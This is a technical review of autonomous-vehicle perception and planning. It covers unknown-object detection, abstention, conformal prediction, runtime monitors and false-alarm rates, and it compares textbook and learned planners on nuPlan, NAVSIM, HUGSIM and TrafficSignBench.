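| Fixed class list | The software gives every object one label from a set list | A short list that engineers can test class by class | Unlisted objects, which appear under the name of a listed one |
| Unknown-obstacle class | A catch-all label covers whatever fits no other class | Notice that something is there | What it is, how heavy it is and whether it will move |
| Confidence threshold | The software abstains when its score is too low | One number to turn up or down | Confident mistakes, and objects that never received a score |
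| Unfamiliar-input detector | A separate score measures how far the input differs from the training data | A warning that the usual error rates may not apply | Whether the unfamiliar thing is dangerous |
| Operating-domain monitor | Rules compare position, speed or weather with permitted ranges | A plain reason for stopping, such as fog | Failures inside the permitted ranges, and conditions that no sensor measures |

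### Fixed lists and the unknown obstacle

A short list suits a weapon with permitted target types better than a car, which must also avoid things that nobody thought to list. Li, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show a laser-based model with a fixed list labelling an armchair in the road as road surface, which a planner would treat as free space. (Unstable labels are dangerous too: the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 had repeatedly reclassified her.)

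Confidence scores don't reliably show when a model has misidentified an unfamiliar object. In *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*, Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) adapted several existing detection methods to laser data and found that the models tended to label unfamiliar objects as ordinary ones with high confidence.

One possible remedy is an "unknown obstacle" class, but engineers need examples of unknown objects to train it. Driving datasets contain leftover points that belong to none of the training classes. Li and colleagues report that using these as examples roughly halved a model's score for finding and outlining ordinary objects, from 52.7 to 27.0 out of 100. The leftovers are mostly a few repetitive things, such as rubbish bins, parking meters and lamps, and a model can learn to spot those without learning anything general about unfamiliar objects. When they instead made artificial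 obstacles by raising patches of recorded road surface into random smooth bumps, and gave the leftovers a weaker label, the score for ordinary objects was 52.4. A catch-all class therefore need not greatly reduce a model's ability to recognize ordinary objects.

### Abstention and the risk-coverage curve

Software that can abstain has two parts, a model $f$ that produces an answer and a selection function $g$ that decides whether to release it. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (2026), which traces the idea back to work by Chow in 1957, writes the combination as

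$$h(x) = \begin{cases} f(x) & \text{if } g(x) = 1 \\ \text{abstain} & \text{if } g(x) = 0 \end{cases}$$

$g(x) = 1$ when the confidence score reaches a set threshold. Coverage is the share of cases that the software answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold varies.

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 objects and gets 80 wrong. With no confidence threshold, coverage is 100 percent and risk is 8 percent. At a threshold of 0.6, it might answer 900 and get 36 wrong, so coverage is 90 percent and risk is 4 percent. At 0.9, it might answer 600 and get 6 wrong, so coverage is 60 percent and risk is 1 percent. If the confidence score were unrelated to accuracy, the curve of risk against coverage would be flat, because the software would withhold right and wrong answers at the same rate. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for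 Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) cautions that risk estimates become unreliable when fewer than about 50 answers remain. This is a problem for safety work, where the low-risk end of the curve matters most, because that end has the fewest answers.

If a wrong answer is $C$ times as bad as an abstention, the software should abstain whenever its chance of error exceeds $1/C$. If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as a needless stop, the threshold is a 0.1 percent chance of error. Few perception models have confidence scores accurate enough to apply such a rule.

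*Deep Neural Network Based Roadwork Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows the tradeoff between false detections and missed objects. With high thresholds, almost every roadwork object the detector reported was real, but for two of the four classes it found only about 75 percent of the objects present. Most of the missed objects were far away, and the detector would probably find them as the car approached. That delay is acceptable for mapping roadworks, but a car that needs the detection to brake would have less distance in which to stop.

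The curve also omits some failures. If a detector never proposes an object, it produces neither an answer to count as wrong nor an abstention to alert anyone.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of possible answers, and guarantees how often the set contains the right one. The engineer picks a tolerable miss rate $\alpha$ and sets aside $n$ labelled examples that the model has not trained on. For each example, the engineer computes a score $s$ that is high when the model did badly, such as one minus the probability that it gave the true class. The cut-off $q$ is the score in position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, counting from the smallest. For a new input $x$, the software returns every class whose score is no higher than $q$:

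$$C(x) = \{\, y : s(x,y) \le q \,\}, \qquad P\big(Y \in C(X)\big) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

With 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, the cut-off is the 950th smallest score. If that score is 0.7, the set contains every class with a probability of at least 0.3. If the model rates an object 0.55 car, 0.35 van and 0.10 lorry, the set is "car or van", which a supervisor may find easier to use than the number 0.55 alone.

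The guarantee holds regardless of how good the model is, as long as the calibration examples and the new input are *exchangeable*, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Random draws from one source meet this condition, but it fails when a car is calibrated in summer and driven in snow.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across all inputs. A 95 percent guarantee permits about 500 misses in 10,000 scenes. If 10 of those scenes contain something unfamiliar, all 10 could be among the misses. And if "armchair" isn't on the class list, the software can't return a set that contains the right answer for an armchair.

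### False alarms when unfamiliar scenes are rare

Detectors for unfamiliar inputs address this gap more directly, but they are hard to use when unfamiliar scenes are rare. Take the same 10,000 scenes, 10 of them unfamiliar, and a detector that catches 95 percent of the unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest:

$$0.95 \times 10 = 9.5 \quad \text{real alarms}, \qquad 0.01 \times 9{,}990 = 99.9 \quad \text{false alarms}$$

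The detector raises about 109 alarms, of which fewer than 10 are real. If each scene is ten seconds of driving and the car stops at every alarm, it makes a needless stop about every 17 minutes. A remote operator who answers the alarms will find nothing wrong more than nine times out of ten, and may well start approving them without looking. To make half the alarms real, engineers would have to cut the false-flag rate to about 0.1 percent without losing any detections.

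A false-alarm rate of about 1 percent is realistic for current research systems. In *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026), a last-resort braking monitor issued needless brake commands in 799 of 71,497 simulated trials that called for no braking, or 1.12 percent. *LSRE* (2025) reports a hazard classifier that raised false alarms in 8.29 percent of frames over 30 minutes of normal simulated driving. Filtering the warnings over time to remove brief flickers reduced this to 0.98 percent, though such filters can also delay real warnings.

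False-trigger rates can change sharply on a new road. The monitor in *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) raised 0.34 false triggers per minute in ordinary driving, based on only two triggers in under six minutes. On eight minutes of recordings from an unfamiliar highway, the rate was 7.5 per minute. Part of the monitor looked for a yellow centre line, which the highway didn't have.

Nekrasov and colleagues built the STU dataset to test detection of unfamiliar objects on real roads. They recorded 70 sequences with a 128-beam laser scanner and staged 68 of them by placing objects such as chairs, buckets and surfboards on quiet roads. They scored detection only for objects within 50 metres that returned more than five laser points. A car braking at 4.05 m/s² needs about 50 metres to stop from 72 km/h, so the results don't cover motorway speeds.

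On the 51 test sequences, Li and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 3.3 percent of ordinary points at the threshold where it caught 95 percent of the points on unfamiliar objects. The best earlier method in their comparison wrongly flagged 58 percent. Even at the lower rate, a scan with 100,000 ordinary points would produce 3,300 false points. The software must then group flagged points into objects, and after grouping it found only 25.6 percent of the unfamiliar objects. An older method found 26.1 percent, with far more false detections. The detector may have flagged part of some missed objects but got their outlines wrong. Setting the 95 percent threshold also requires the test labels, which engineers won't have on the road.

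Kang and Seo (2026), in *CUSP*, trained an alarm for a small wheeled off-road robot on human judgement of danger rather than on novelty, because unfamiliar ground may be safe and familiar ground can tip a robot over. A person supervised the robot and took control before it failed. Three annotators then watched the video and marked the earliest moment at which continuing would have led into the hazard. The alarm learned to predict that moment from camera images, the robot's speed and its planned path, and it sounded only when evidence built up over several frames.

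Kang and Seo tested their alarm and nine earlier methods at five new sites with 142 hazards, tuning each method to a target of ten false alarms an hour. Their alarm caught 85 hazards, while the best earlier method caught 26. Another, which used conformal scores, caught 21. When they trained their model on the moment of takeover instead of the earlier moment of danger, it caught only 34, so much of the gain came from the training labels.

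The alarm still missed 57 of the 142 hazards, or 40 percent. The sites were also unusually dangerous, with that many hazards alongside about three and a half hours of normal driving. On a route with one hazard every ten hours, the same setting would give about 100 false alarms for each hazard.

### Monitors for the operating domain

A system's operating domain rarely matches its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside the operating domain of a car built for Europe. A rare European sign could be inside the domain but missing from the training data. A monitor that checks the car's location would detect that the car was in China, but not that it had encountered a rare European sign.

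In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three kinds of monitor on a model that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. The operating-domain monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle against the permitted approach. The unfamiliar-input monitor compared four image properties, including brightness and saturation, with their usual ranges in the training images. The model-failure monitor looked for unusual values inside the network.

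On 2,212 synthetic images of runways that the model had not seen, it made an error in 20.2 percent. All three monitors together cut the missed errors to 10.5 percent of images. They also needlessly rejected 31.1 percent of all images, which is about 39 percent of those that the model had read correctly. In terms of coverage and risk, their figures look much worse:

| Monitors in use | Coverage: images accepted | Risk: errors among accepted images | Errors among rejected images |
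|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20.2% | none rejected |
| Operating domain | 79.5% | 19.6% | 22% |
| Unfamiliar input | 80.9% | 19.9% | 21% |
| Model failure | 89.4% | 18.1% | 38% |
| All three | 59.2% | 17.7% | 24% |

Rejecting images at random would leave the risk at 20.2 percent. The operating-domain and unfamiliar-input monitors barely improved on that, and missed errors fell mostly because the system answered less often. Only the model-failure monitor was clearly better than chance at identifying errors.

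The unfamiliar-input monitor did much better when Dario and colleagues corrupted the images. With heavy noise, the model erred on 81.6 percent of images and the monitor rejected every one. In moderate fog, the monitor rejected 79 percent of images, although the model still classified most of those correctly. With moderate frosted blur, the model erred on 38.6 percent of images, and the monitor caught only 6.0 of those 38.6 percentage points.

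An operating-domain monitor has a purpose even when it predicts errors poorly, because nobody has shown that the rest of the system works outside the domain. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes a vehicle that leaves its domain unnoticed and can still drive but can no longer carry out its fallback, a problem that stays hidden until something else fails. The University of York guidance already calls for developers to show that a vehicle detects when it leaves its domain. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) also calls for them to show that it measures each condition correctly. Dario and colleagues' monitor could not have met the measurement requirement for weather, because their operating domain requires clear daylight and the dataset had no weather records.

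A status light can mislead a supervisor for similar reasons. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (2026) examined the indicator that tells drivers whether a lane-keeping system has detected the lane markings. The vehicle model alone predicted the indicator's state with a score of 0.73, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding all the driving conditions raised the score only to 0.80. A driver who changes cars may therefore have to relearn what the absence of a warning means.

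### Open vocabularies

Open-vocabulary recognition removes the fixed list of object categories. The model learns from images paired with text, and converts both image regions and written phrases into sets of numbers. It labels each region with the phrase whose numbers are closest to the region's. Engineers can add "armchair" by typing the word, whereas a model with a fixed list would need new labelled examples and more training.

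A model that accepts typed phrases is harder to test than one with a fixed list of classes. Engineers can measure an error rate for each of 20 classes, but not for every phrase that someone might type, and changing the phrases can change the result for the same object. The model also selects the closest phrase it was given, so it still needs a threshold or an unknown class for objects that match none of them.

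Correctly naming an object may not be enough to decide what the car should do. *Detecting What Matters* (2025) gives the example of a heavy metal object in the lane that a detector mistakes for trash. An open-vocabulary model could correctly label it "debris", but the planner would still lack the information to determine whether the car can safely drive over it. For braking, an obstacle's accurate size and position are probably more useful than its name. The name is more useful to a remote operator, who can decide faster about "armchair in lane" than about "unknown obstacle".

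### Whether better vision improves driving

In *Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Zhang, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested whether general improvements in vision also improve planning. They trained the internal image features of three end-to-end planners to resemble those of a visual foundation model, a large network trained on broad image data. They then removed the large model, so the planners were no bigger or slower than before.

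All three planners improved on a driving benchmark that scores collisions, lane keeping, progress and comfort out of 100. Their scores rose from 83.6 to 89.0, from 84.5 to 91.9 and from 72.8 to 83.7. As a control, Zhang and colleagues repeated the training on two of the planners with a large model that had random weights, and both scores fell by nearly 2 points, so the gains came from visual knowledge. In a closed-loop simulator that none of the planners had trained on, the gains were smaller, between 2.7 and 6.4 points, and the best planner scored only 28.6 out of 100.

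Better recognition did not reliably lead to better driving. Zhang and colleagues compared five foundation models for one planner and measured how well the planner drove and how well it drew an overhead map of its surroundings. The model that improved the map most, by 3.0 points, improved driving least, by 5.2 points. Another improved the map by only 0.5 points and driving by 5.4. The driving gains were so close that their order may mean little, but map accuracy clearly didn't predict them. Without the planner's usual training in map drawing and object detection, the choice of foundation model mattered more, and the driving gains ranged from 3.8 to 6.5 points.

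The map score is also a weak measure of the recognition that matters most for safety. It averages seven classes, and for pedestrians the overlap between the drawn and true positions was at most 0.2 percent with all five models. Pedestrians cover very little of a map seen from above, so small position errors greatly reduce the overlap. Zhang and colleagues show cases where the planner drew a more complete map and still chose a poor path. They did not test real vehicles or open-vocabulary naming. One of their five models, SAM 3, can find objects from short text phrases, but they used only its internal features.

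### From a recognition error to its consequences

Dataset tests usually count every error equally, so missing a parked car 50 metres away in another lane lowers a detector's score as much as missing a car 10 metres ahead on a collision course. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the hardest braking needed to avoid a missed object and the total speed the car would lose by braking for a phantom one. In one recording, a phantom about 20 metres ahead lasted 19 seconds and would have slowed a car travelling at about 8 m/s by 7.2 m/s.

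Across three perception systems and two datasets, 65 to 93 percent of errors fell below the thresholds that Kaul and colleagues set for a critical event. Weighing errors by their consequences can also reverse a ranking. On one dataset, AB3DMOT produced about 36,000 phantom cars and CenterPoint about 40,000, but AB3DMOT's phantoms lasted longer and caused one and a half times as much needless slowing. A third system, BEVFusion, had by far the fewest phantoms but the highest number of critical misses, 919 compared with AB3DMOT's 696. A buyer who compared only phantoms would choose BEVFusion and might not notice the extra misses.

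These estimates are rough. The calculation ignores lanes, so about 90 percent of the missed cars it rated critical on that dataset were not in the vehicle's path. The drives were also recorded, so the vehicle could not respond to the errors. If a real planner braked for a phantom, the phantom might vanish or the car behind might get too close. Kaul and colleagues recommend their measures for finding errors worth investigating, but say these measures cannot replace closed-loop tests.

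## Simulated driving: written rules against learned planning

Two planners that receive the same list of objects can drive very differently. Driverless-car companies disagree about how much of the planner should be written by hand and how much a network should learn from data.

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI team, argues for learning all of it. In a post on X, reproduced by the blogger qwagrox in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, he wrote that human values are very hard to codify and easier to learn from data. His talk *Building Foundational Models for Robotics at Tesla* (2026) develops the puddle example. An engineer might write one rule against entering the oncoming lane and another against driving through puddles. At a large puddle, the two rules conflict. The right choice depends on whether a car is coming and whether the driver can see far enough to know. Elluswamy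 calls this a tiny trolley problem and thinks the system has to decide based on the whole scene, because separate rules can't resolve the conflict.

His other main argument concerns the interface between perception and planning. One Tesla waited for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road, and another backed up and drove around some stationary geese. The birds' leg movements show which of them mean to cross, but he doubts anyone would build a detector for chicken legs to pass this information to a separate planner. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports that in an end-to-end model, the training signal runs from the controls back to the sensors. Perception can therefore learn to keep whatever details help the driving. His best example, in *A Peek into Tesla's Autonomous Future*, is a highway clip in which a car ahead spins. The Tesla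 requests about 4 m/s² of braking before the other car hits the barrier and bounces back into its lane. Tesla chose these clips, and they don't show how often the network gets such cases wrong.

Waymo agrees with part of this. In its August 2026 account, it writes that its early collection of specialised modules became unmaintainable, and that it now prefers fewer, larger models that learn from data what is relevant. But it rejects a single network that turns pixels into steering, because engineers can't easily tell how such a network reaches a decision. It relies on the separate validation layer described earlier to block unsafe paths. In Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, Waymo's Srikanth Thirumalai says that even the best AI models hallucinate, that a car has no "refresh" button, and that pure end-to-end systems did not meet Waymo's safety bar at the scale at which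 it operates.

The best argument for Waymo's design is probably that it is easier for a checker to recognise a bad path than for a planner to find a good one. But Waymo's checker uses reinforcement learning, so it isn't simply a list of written rules. Waymo also gives no figures for how often the checker intervenes or is wrong. Axios notes that the standards Waymo wants the industry to adopt would favour Waymo, which has years of testing behind it.

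Both companies use learned planners, and they differ over whether something outside the main network should be able to overrule it. Researchers can't run either company's software, but they can test the underlying claims on public models.

### How a textbook planner chooses a path

In *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones*, Look (2026) built sixteen planners from methods long described in robotics textbooks. Each combines a path source, which determines where to drive, with a trajectory method, which sets the speed and how far the car may deviate from the path. The best combination in his photorealistic tests was hybrid A\* followed by optimisation.

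Suppose the planner's car is 20 metres behind a stationary car. The planner first picks a goal, a point along the road just beyond what its car can reach in 3 seconds. Hybrid A\* then searches for a path to the goal by joining short arcs that the car can steer. At each step, it extends the partial path with the lowest total of cost so far and estimated remaining cost. It rejects any arc on which the car's full outline would overlap a static obstacle. The result might be a curve to the left of the stationary car.

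The optimiser turns this curve into a timed plan. It looks for the steering and acceleration commands $u$ that give the lowest total cost over the next 3 seconds:

$$\min_{x,u} \sum_k J_k \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$$

Here $x_k$ is the car's position, heading and speed at step $k$, and $f$ is a simple model of how a car moves. The cost $J_k$ covers comfort, speed and distance from the path, with penalties for getting close to other road users or leaving the road. The solver can get stuck on a mediocre solution, so it starts from several initial guesses, including paths shifted to either side and a plan to brake. The planner returns the lowest-cost result that avoids collisions, which it checks by comparing the car's planned position at each moment with the forecast position of every other road user.

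Engineers can trace the planner's choice to the penalties and forecasts that produced it. For example, passing on the left might incur 3 penalty points for leaving the path, 2 for closeness and 1 for discomfort, a total of 6. Braking might incur 9 for lost speed and 2 for discomfort, a total of 11, so the planner passes. If a forecast puts an oncoming car in the gap, the planner rejects the left-hand plan as a collision and brakes instead. Engineers can't trace the forecast itself in this way, because a learned network made it.

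Look set the cost weights by random search on 120 recorded scenes, choosing weights that gave few collisions and kept the car close to the human driver's path. His "written" planners therefore also learned from human driving, though only a handful of numbers that an engineer can read.

### How nuPlan, NAVSIM and HUGSIM score driving

Researchers compare planners mostly on a few public benchmarks, and these differ in what the planner sees and whether the traffic responds to it.

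| Benchmark | What the planner receives | How a run works |
|---|---|---|
| nuPlan | The true position of every object, and a detailed map | 15 seconds in closed loop; other cars replay a recording or follow a simple car-following rule |
| NAVSIM | Real camera and laser recordings | The planner commits to one 4-second path; other traffic replays the recording |
| HUGSIM | Camera images rendered from 3D reconstructions of real streets | Closed loop for up to about 100 seconds; some inserted cars try to hit the vehicle |

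nuPlan's closed-loop score runs from 0 to 100. Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, explain that it averages progress, time to collision, speed-limit compliance and comfort, then multiplies the result by penalties. Most at-fault collisions reduce the score for that scenario to zero.

nuPlan also has an open-loop score, which measures how closely a planner forecasts what the human driver did. The two can point in opposite directions. Dauner and colleagues built a small network that ignored all other traffic and simply continued along the lane. It got the best open-loop score of any single planner they tested, 86, but only 50 to 54 in closed loop, where its small errors built up until it drifted off the road. Elluswamy gives the same warning about models trained on human driving, whose open-loop results can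 look excellent without leading to good driving.

In *NAVSIM* (2024), the score for each scene is

$$\text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{EP} + 5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C}}{12}$$

NC is 0 if the car causes a collision with another road user, and DAC is 0 if it leaves the drivable area. The other scores measure progress (EP), time to collision (TTC) and comfort (C), each from 0 to 1. A car that safely stands still when it could have moved gets 7/12, or 0.58. The benchmark's designers removed easy scenes because a car that held its speed and direction scored 79 percent on the unfiltered recordings. On the filtered recordings, it scored 22 percent and the human drivers scored 95 percent. According to Zhang and colleagues, a later version adds checks such as whether the car obeys traffic lights and drives in the correct direction. But the planner receives sensor data only once, so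 NAVSIM can't measure errors that accumulate over a longer drive, a limitation that *BLUE* (2026) also points out.

HUGSIM comes closest to real driving of the three. *HUGSIM* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2024) scores each moment of a drive for collisions, staying on the road, time to collision and comfort. The final score is the average over the drive multiplied by the share of the route completed. A car that averages 0.9 but crashes 60 percent of the way scores 54 out of 100, and a car that never moves scores 0. The test set that *Latent-WAM++* (2026) describes has 436 scenarios: 80 easy, 157 medium, 96 hard and 103 extreme.

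### Sixteen planners on the same perception

Earlier successes for rule-based planners on nuPlan came with perfect information about the surroundings. Look wanted to know whether such planners would still drive well on the noisy output of a learned model. He used UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model with separate parts for tracking, mapping, forecasting and planning. (Some companies call this design "modular" end-to-end, in contrast to a "monolithic" network, as Yoshida reports in *Has Waymo Gone End-to-End AI?*)

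Look froze UniAD and replaced only its final plan. His planners read UniAD's detected objects, forecasts and road outlines, and sent six waypoints to the same controller. The planners had no detailed map, and he did no tuning for HUGSIM. Since everything else was identical, any difference in driving came from the planner.

UniAD's own planner scored 32.0. Nine of the sixteen textbook planners scored higher and seven scored lower:

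| Path source | Lattice | Optimisation | Distance–time search | Dynamic window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference line | 34.9 | 35.6 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| A\* | 35.9 | 33.8 | 26.2 | 35.7 |
| Hybrid A\* | 35.1 | **41.8** | 30.7 | 33.9 |
| RRT\* | 30.7 | 41.0 | 31.2 | 28.0 |

The reference line follows the road and ignores obstacles, A\* searches a plain grid, and RRT\* grows a tree of random samples. Among the trajectory methods, a lattice compares many preset curves, and the distance–time search fixes the path and chooses only the speed. The dynamic window considers the speeds and turns the car can reach in the next half second.

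The standard error of each difference from UniAD was about 1.5 points, so many of these results are close to a tie. Six gains and two losses were larger than two standard errors. The two best planners, with gains of 9.7 and 9.0 points, both used optimisation on a path the car could steer. With optimisation on the plain reference line, the gain was only 3.6 points. Textbook methods do not guarantee good driving, and performance depends heavily on which ones are combined.

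The gain from the best planner also depended on what the other cars did:

| What the inserted car did | Gain (standard error) | Hybrid A\* and optimisation | UniAD's planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stood still | 18.8 (4.2) | 45.4 | 26.6 |
| Came towards the vehicle | 17.8 (4.1) | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Crossed its path | 15.1 (8.0) | 37.1 | 22.0 |
| Drove the same way | 10.8 (3.4) | 54.9 | 44.0 |
| No inserted car | 8.1 (3.0) | 67.4 | 59.3 |
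| Steered at the vehicle | −1.0 (2.8) | 12.9 | 13.9 |

UniAD's planner hit the standing car in 31 of 80 scenarios, and the textbook planner hit it in 13. In one run, both planners received the same detection of a car standing 20 metres ahead. UniAD's planner kept driving and hit the car after 4 seconds, while the textbook planner passed it on the left.

An explicit collision check didn't help against cars that steered at the vehicle, because it relied on UniAD's forecasts, which didn't predict the attack. Sometimes UniAD's planner avoided a collision only because it was faster and had already passed when the other car arrived.

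All sixteen planners collided less often per step than UniAD's planner, but only the best two also completed more of the route. The others drove more slowly and didn't get as far. Even the best one started slowly, reaching 2.2 m/s after one second, compared with 3.5 m/s for UniAD's. Slow driving doesn't appear to explain the whole gain. When *Look* checked, the gain was largest (14.6 points) in scenarios where the two planners drove at nearly the same speed, and smallest (4.0 points) where the textbook planner was much slower.

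These results count against the strong form of Elluswamy's argument about interfaces. UniAD's planner can use the network's internal features, while the textbook planners received only its readable outputs. If the lost information were the main problem, the textbook planners should have done worse. UniAD's planner hit a car in 182 runs. In 31 of these, the textbook planner completed the route on the same perception, so the readable outputs contained the information needed to avoid the crash. In another 131, both planners hit a car, and Look couldn't tell whether perception or planning caused the crashes. He didn't run the planners on the simulator's true object positions, which would have helped separate the two causes.

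Some evidence also supported Elluswamy's side. The textbook planner left the route more often in turns because UniAD's road outlines often missed the branch the planner needed.

UniAD is far from the best learned model. WA-JEPA, a learned model that predicts both the scene and the car's actions, scored 44.9 on the same scenarios, ahead of the best textbook planner at 41.8. WA-JEPA did better on the easy and medium scenarios, while the textbook planner led on the hard ones, 34.8 to 30.6. WA-JEPA has its own perception, so the scores compare whole systems, not just planners, and nobody has yet tried a textbook planner on WA-JEPA's outputs. Look also lists scores of up to 54.7 for learned models on other versions of the simulator. Those scores are only a rough guide, since UniAD's score ranges from 25.7 to 34.5 across versions.

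### Adding rules to a learned planner

UniAD's planner was also only partly learned, with a hand-written step that pushes the path away from space the model predicts other vehicles will occupy. Zhou and colleagues credit this step for UniAD's advantage over another learned model in most complex scenarios, though it also made the path less smooth.

Published nuPlan results that Look collected show the effect of such a combination more directly. Val14 is a set of 1,118 ordinary scenarios, and Test14-hard is a harder set. These are the scores with traffic that reacts:

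| Planner | Type | Val14 | Test14-hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion Planner | Learned | 82.8 | 69.2 |
| Diffusion Planner with refinement | Learned, plus rules | 92.9 | 82.0 |
| PLUTO | Learned, plus rules | 89.7 | 76.9 |
| CaRL | Learned by trial and error | 90.6 | – |
| PDM-Closed | Written rules | 92.1 | 75.2 |
| Look's lattice on the map route | Written rules | 90.4 | 79.3 |

Adding rule-based refinement to Diffusion Planner raised its Val14 score from 82.8 to 92.9, and its score on the hard set by nearly 13 points. When the other traffic only replayed a recording, the Val14 gain was smaller, from 89.9 to 94.3. These results are fairly good evidence for Waymo's idea that a learned planner benefits from a second component that can change its output, but weaker evidence for Waymo's own layer, which relies on AI and which nobody outside the company has tested in this way.

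CaRL reached 90.6 without added rules by practising in simulation, whereas Diffusion Planner learned by imitating human drivers. Some of the apparent weakness of learned planners may therefore come from imitation. Human drivers rarely crash, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of what to do just before a crash. Tesla and Waymo both say that they use, or can use, simulated practice partly for this reason. Simulated practice still requires someone to write the reward that the planner is trained to maximise.

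### Traffic signs

A planner can score well on these benchmarks and still break the law. In *TrafficSignBench*, Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues (2026) wrote automatic checkers for 34 traffic signs and placed the signs on real street layouts from Moscow. They designed scenarios in which breaking the rule offered an advantage, such as routing scenarios where the shortest way to the destination led down a prohibited street. A run counts as a success only if the car obeys the sign *and* reaches its destination.

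Across 5,800 test scenarios, standard planners succeeded 2.9 to 9.0 percent of the time. These included several versions of a simple rule-based planner that follows the car ahead, whose written rules didn't help because they didn't cover the signs. The low scores are weaker evidence of poor planning than they appear, because none of these planners had explicit access to the sign rules.

Smirnova and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to add written constraints inside the area that a sign governs, such as hard braking before a stop line, without changing the planner. The best planner with constraints, CaRL, went from 2.9 to 80.0 percent. It also collided less (13 percent of runs instead of 21) and reached its destination more often, although its efficiency score fell from 149 to 122. The other remedy was to train a learned planner, PlanT-2, on examples of driving that obeyed the signs.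 Both remedies worked on PlanT-2, but for different signs:

| Version of PlanT-2 | Priority | Speed | Obstacles | Routing | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.8% | 29.8% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 5.9% |
| With written constraints | 82.6% | 98.0% | 79.6% | 38.8% | 67.3% |
| With further training | 57.2% | 96.2% | 90.8% | 58.4% | 72.3% |

Constraints worked better than training for making the car give way, which mostly means stopping at the right time. But training worked better when the car had to find another route, presumably because blocking a forbidden action doesn't give the planner a new one. The retrained planner had learned to use the signs themselves, since hiding the signs' identity cut its success rate from 72.8 to 15.4 percent on a sample of the scenarios.

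Elluswamy could fairly say that the retrained planner learned its values from data and did better than the same planner had with written constraints, but written rules still shaped that data. Smirnova and colleagues produced it by running eight planners that followed written constraints and keeping the best runs that had obeyed the sign.

After retraining, obeying the sign was no longer the planner's main difficulty. It broke the rule in only 3.4 percent of runs, but in 24.7 percent it obeyed the sign and still failed to reach its destination. A company that reported only compliance would miss most of the planner's failures.

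Rules for traffic signs are also easy to write because a government has already written them down, whereas no law specifies how long a driver should wait for a chicken in the road.

### Perfect inputs, familiar metrics and real roads

nuPlan gives the planner the true position of every object, and TrafficSignBench gives rule-aware planners the identity of every sign. Both therefore leave out the recognition errors that make real driving hard, and both probably flatter planners that depend on precise inputs. HUGSIM is much better in this respect, which is why Look's results there are more informative than his nuPlan scores.

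A planner can also score well because its rules resemble the test. Dauner and colleagues based their winning entry in the 2023 nuPlan competition on PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner. It simulates 15 candidate paths and scores them with a function that they say closely resembles nuPlan's metric. PDM-Closed scored 92 with reactive traffic, while a replay of the human driver's recorded path scored 80. Few people would conclude that PDM-Closed drives better than a person. In the replay, the simulated car sometimes strayed from the recorded path, and the traffic no longer behaved as it had for the human. NAVSIM adopted PDM-Closed's scoring method and measures progress relative to what PDM-Closed could achieve.

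PDM-Closed did much worse in unusual situations. *Can Vehicle Motion Planning Generalize to Realistic Long-tail Scenarios?* (2024) tested it on rare but realistic ones, where it scored 42 percent, still the best result of any planner compared. It looked only 2 seconds ahead when choosing its speed, and with jaywalkers it did worse than the much simpler car-following rule it was built on. Look's planners use their own cost functions instead of a copy of the metric, and his best one came within about 3 points of PDM-Closed on Val14, so resemblance to the metric can't explain all of the success of written rules on nuPlan, though it may explain some of the gain from refinement.

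Small choices in a metric can reverse a result. On recorded scenes from the nuScenes dataset, Look's lattice planner had a lower collision rate than UniAD's planner under a strict test (0.14 percent against 0.53 percent) but a higher one under a coarse test (0.75 percent against 0.28 percent). Most of the extra collisions came from two scenes in which the coarse test put the car's outline in the wrong place.

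HUGSIM's score ignores driving direction, so a planner loses no points for using the oncoming lane, and this gap matters more for the dispute. The combination that did best on HUGSIM scored only 81.6 on nuPlan's Val14 benchmark with replayed traffic. nuPlan penalises use of the oncoming lane, and paths from a search tend to cut corners through it. Elluswamy's puddle example is about judging when to enter that lane. None of these benchmarks tests that judgement well, so his claim that values are easier to learn than to write remains largely untested in public.

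The simulated traffic isn't very lifelike either. Dauner and colleagues describe nuPlan's replayed cars as too aggressive, because they ignore the vehicle under test, and its reactive cars as too passive. If a planner drives faster than the human driver did, objects can suddenly appear in front of it. HUGSIM inserts only cars, renders moving pedestrians with some blur, and draws objects poorly at very close range, where accuracy matters most. Its extreme scenarios mostly involve cars programmed to cause a crash, which is rare on real streets, so its average scores are useful for ranking planners but not for predicting how often one would crash.

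Tesla and Waymo have built their own simulators, which generate realistic sensor data and respond to the car's actions. Tesla uses its simulator to replay old mistakes with new software. Elluswamy showed one example in which a newer network gave a pedestrian more room than an older network had. The simulator had left out a stop sign from the original scene. He said the sign wasn't the important detail, which was true for that test, but the omission would matter in a test of whether the car stops.

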